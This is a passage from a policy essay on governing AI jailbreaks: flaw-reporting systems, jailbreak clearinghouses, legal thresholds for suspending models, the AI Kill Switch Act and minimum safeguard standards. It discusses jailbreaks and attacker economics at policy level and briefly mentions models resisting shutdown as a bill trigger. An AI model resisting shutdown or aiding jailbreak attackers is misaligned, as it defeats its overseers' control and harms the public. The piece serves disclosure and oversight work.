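FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts, would provide part of this. A finder may now face a form with 7 fields at one organisation and 53 at another. With FLARE-AI, the finder answers a few questions to classify the problem, sees only the relevant fields, and gets one report that they can send to several developers and databases. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, where experts review the report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if necessary, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

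When the system's creators released it on 1 July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The system also can't make developers read the reports they receive or act on them.

Other groups share information more privately. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much members use it. An industry alliance with more than 120 members has proposed SAFE, a confidential channel for reporting security incidents and near misses, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in early August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hadn't joined. Private sharing can speed up repairs, but the public can't tell whether developers are making them.

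A clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign governments would want to steal. It could reduce the risk of theft by deleting the details of each jailbreak once all the repairs for it had passed a retest, but it would have to keep the details longer when a jailbreak had no good repair. Money from developers could also compromise its independence. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions, because a developer couldn't withdraw its money after an unwelcome grade.

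### A legal process for suspending a model

Anthropic objected to the suspension of Fable 5, arguing that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. A standard that allowed no jailbreaks would have that effect, because it would give officials grounds to suspend every model. A workable law has to say how serious a jailbreak must be, and what officials must prove, before they can suspend a model.

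The threshold could require an independent team to reproduce the jailbreak and then try it on tasks that weaker models can't do. In the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a jailbreak gets the top mark for capability gain if it lets the model carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without safeguards. Officials might suspend a model only if a jailbreak got that mark and worked on many targets or through long tasks, and the developer couldn't quickly block it or restrict access. The Fable 5 dispute would then have depended on a test of hard tasks instead of on Amazon's easy examples.

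Officials also need to publish the threshold before they use it. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that OpenAI has never published its Critical standard, even though its framework halts development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that meet that standard. An outsider can't tell whether such a pause ended for a good reason, and the same would be true of a government suspension with secret criteria.

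A severe jailbreak could do harm within hours, but a fair hearing takes weeks. A law could therefore let officials issue an immediate order that expires after, say, seven days unless an independent panel confirms it. The developer would see the evidence, except for secret parts, which would go to experts with security clearance. The developer could also appeal to a court. Officials should also have milder options, such as switching off one capability or limiting the model to verified users.

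The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would allow graduated orders of this kind. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to keep the ability to block accounts, disable individual capabilities, reduce a model's computing power or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after certain incidents, in proportion to the danger. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

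The bill doesn't cover jailbreaks well, though. Its reported triggers concern models that act against their developers' intentions, for example by resisting shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths through unintended conduct. A model that obeys a criminal who has jailbroken it might not qualify. Incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing don't count either, so a severe jailbreak found by a tester probably wouldn't trigger the power before an attacker had used it.

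In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the federal government a broader power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Any power of suspension could discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. After Amazon's report led to the Fable 5 suspension, other companies may hesitate to share what they find. A law could reduce this effect by making suspension less likely when a developer promptly reports and fixes a jailbreak, and by punishing concealment more heavily than the jailbreak itself.

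### Attackers who choose another model

Because attackers can switch models, getting help with a task costs roughly as much as the cheapest jailbreak of any model able to do it. If five capable models each cost $14,000 to jailbreak and a sixth costs $58, raising the cost for each of the first five to $1 million makes no difference to an attacker who knows about the sixth.

This is the best argument for bringing every capable model's safeguards up to a minimum standard before strengthening the best ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require models to meet the minimum standard before public bodies buy them, and use the results to decide which models most need further testing. A purchasing rule is easier to introduce than a general law, but it doesn't bind developers that don't sell to governments.

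The argument weakens when one model is much more capable than the rest, because its safeguards still matter while it leads. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers can get the same capability from that model, regardless of the safeguards on others. Developers and governments can use the time before then to let defenders find and fix vulnerable software.

A minimum standard in one country also leaves models from other countries available online. Governments could agree on a common test more easily than on a common law, and FAR.AI hopes that its standard will serve as a reference point. But a government that sees open-weight models as an advantage for its own industry may have little reason to agree.

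### Voluntary promises and binding rules

Companies could adopt most of these measures without a law, and sometimes they move quickly. Anthropic set up its open channel for cyber jailbreaks within weeks of the Fable 5 suspension. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that its CBRN programme kept the restrictive confidentiality terms. They attribute the difference to pressure from the government, which had intervened over cyber risks. They also report that even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, has no guarantee that a company will act on its findings.

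The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that the companies' safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Anthropic wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would protect a careful company from losing customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards, though they might also benefit established companies, which can more easily afford to comply than new ones.

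Legislators may write the details of a test into binding rules, and within months attackers may have jailbreaks that the test doesn't cover. A law could instead set the duties and penalties and let a technical body update the list of test attacks several times a year. That body would need staff who understand current jailbreaks, and such people are scarce.

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have given CAISI a larger role and $300 million over three years, and required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have checked whether companies followed their own safety plans, so a company with a weak plan could still have passed the audit.

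The same draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. As introduced, its successor, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits, which could prevent other states from copying Illinois. In November, one of the act's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both houses of Congress that month but that their plans for AI remain unclear, and suggests that the states may act first.
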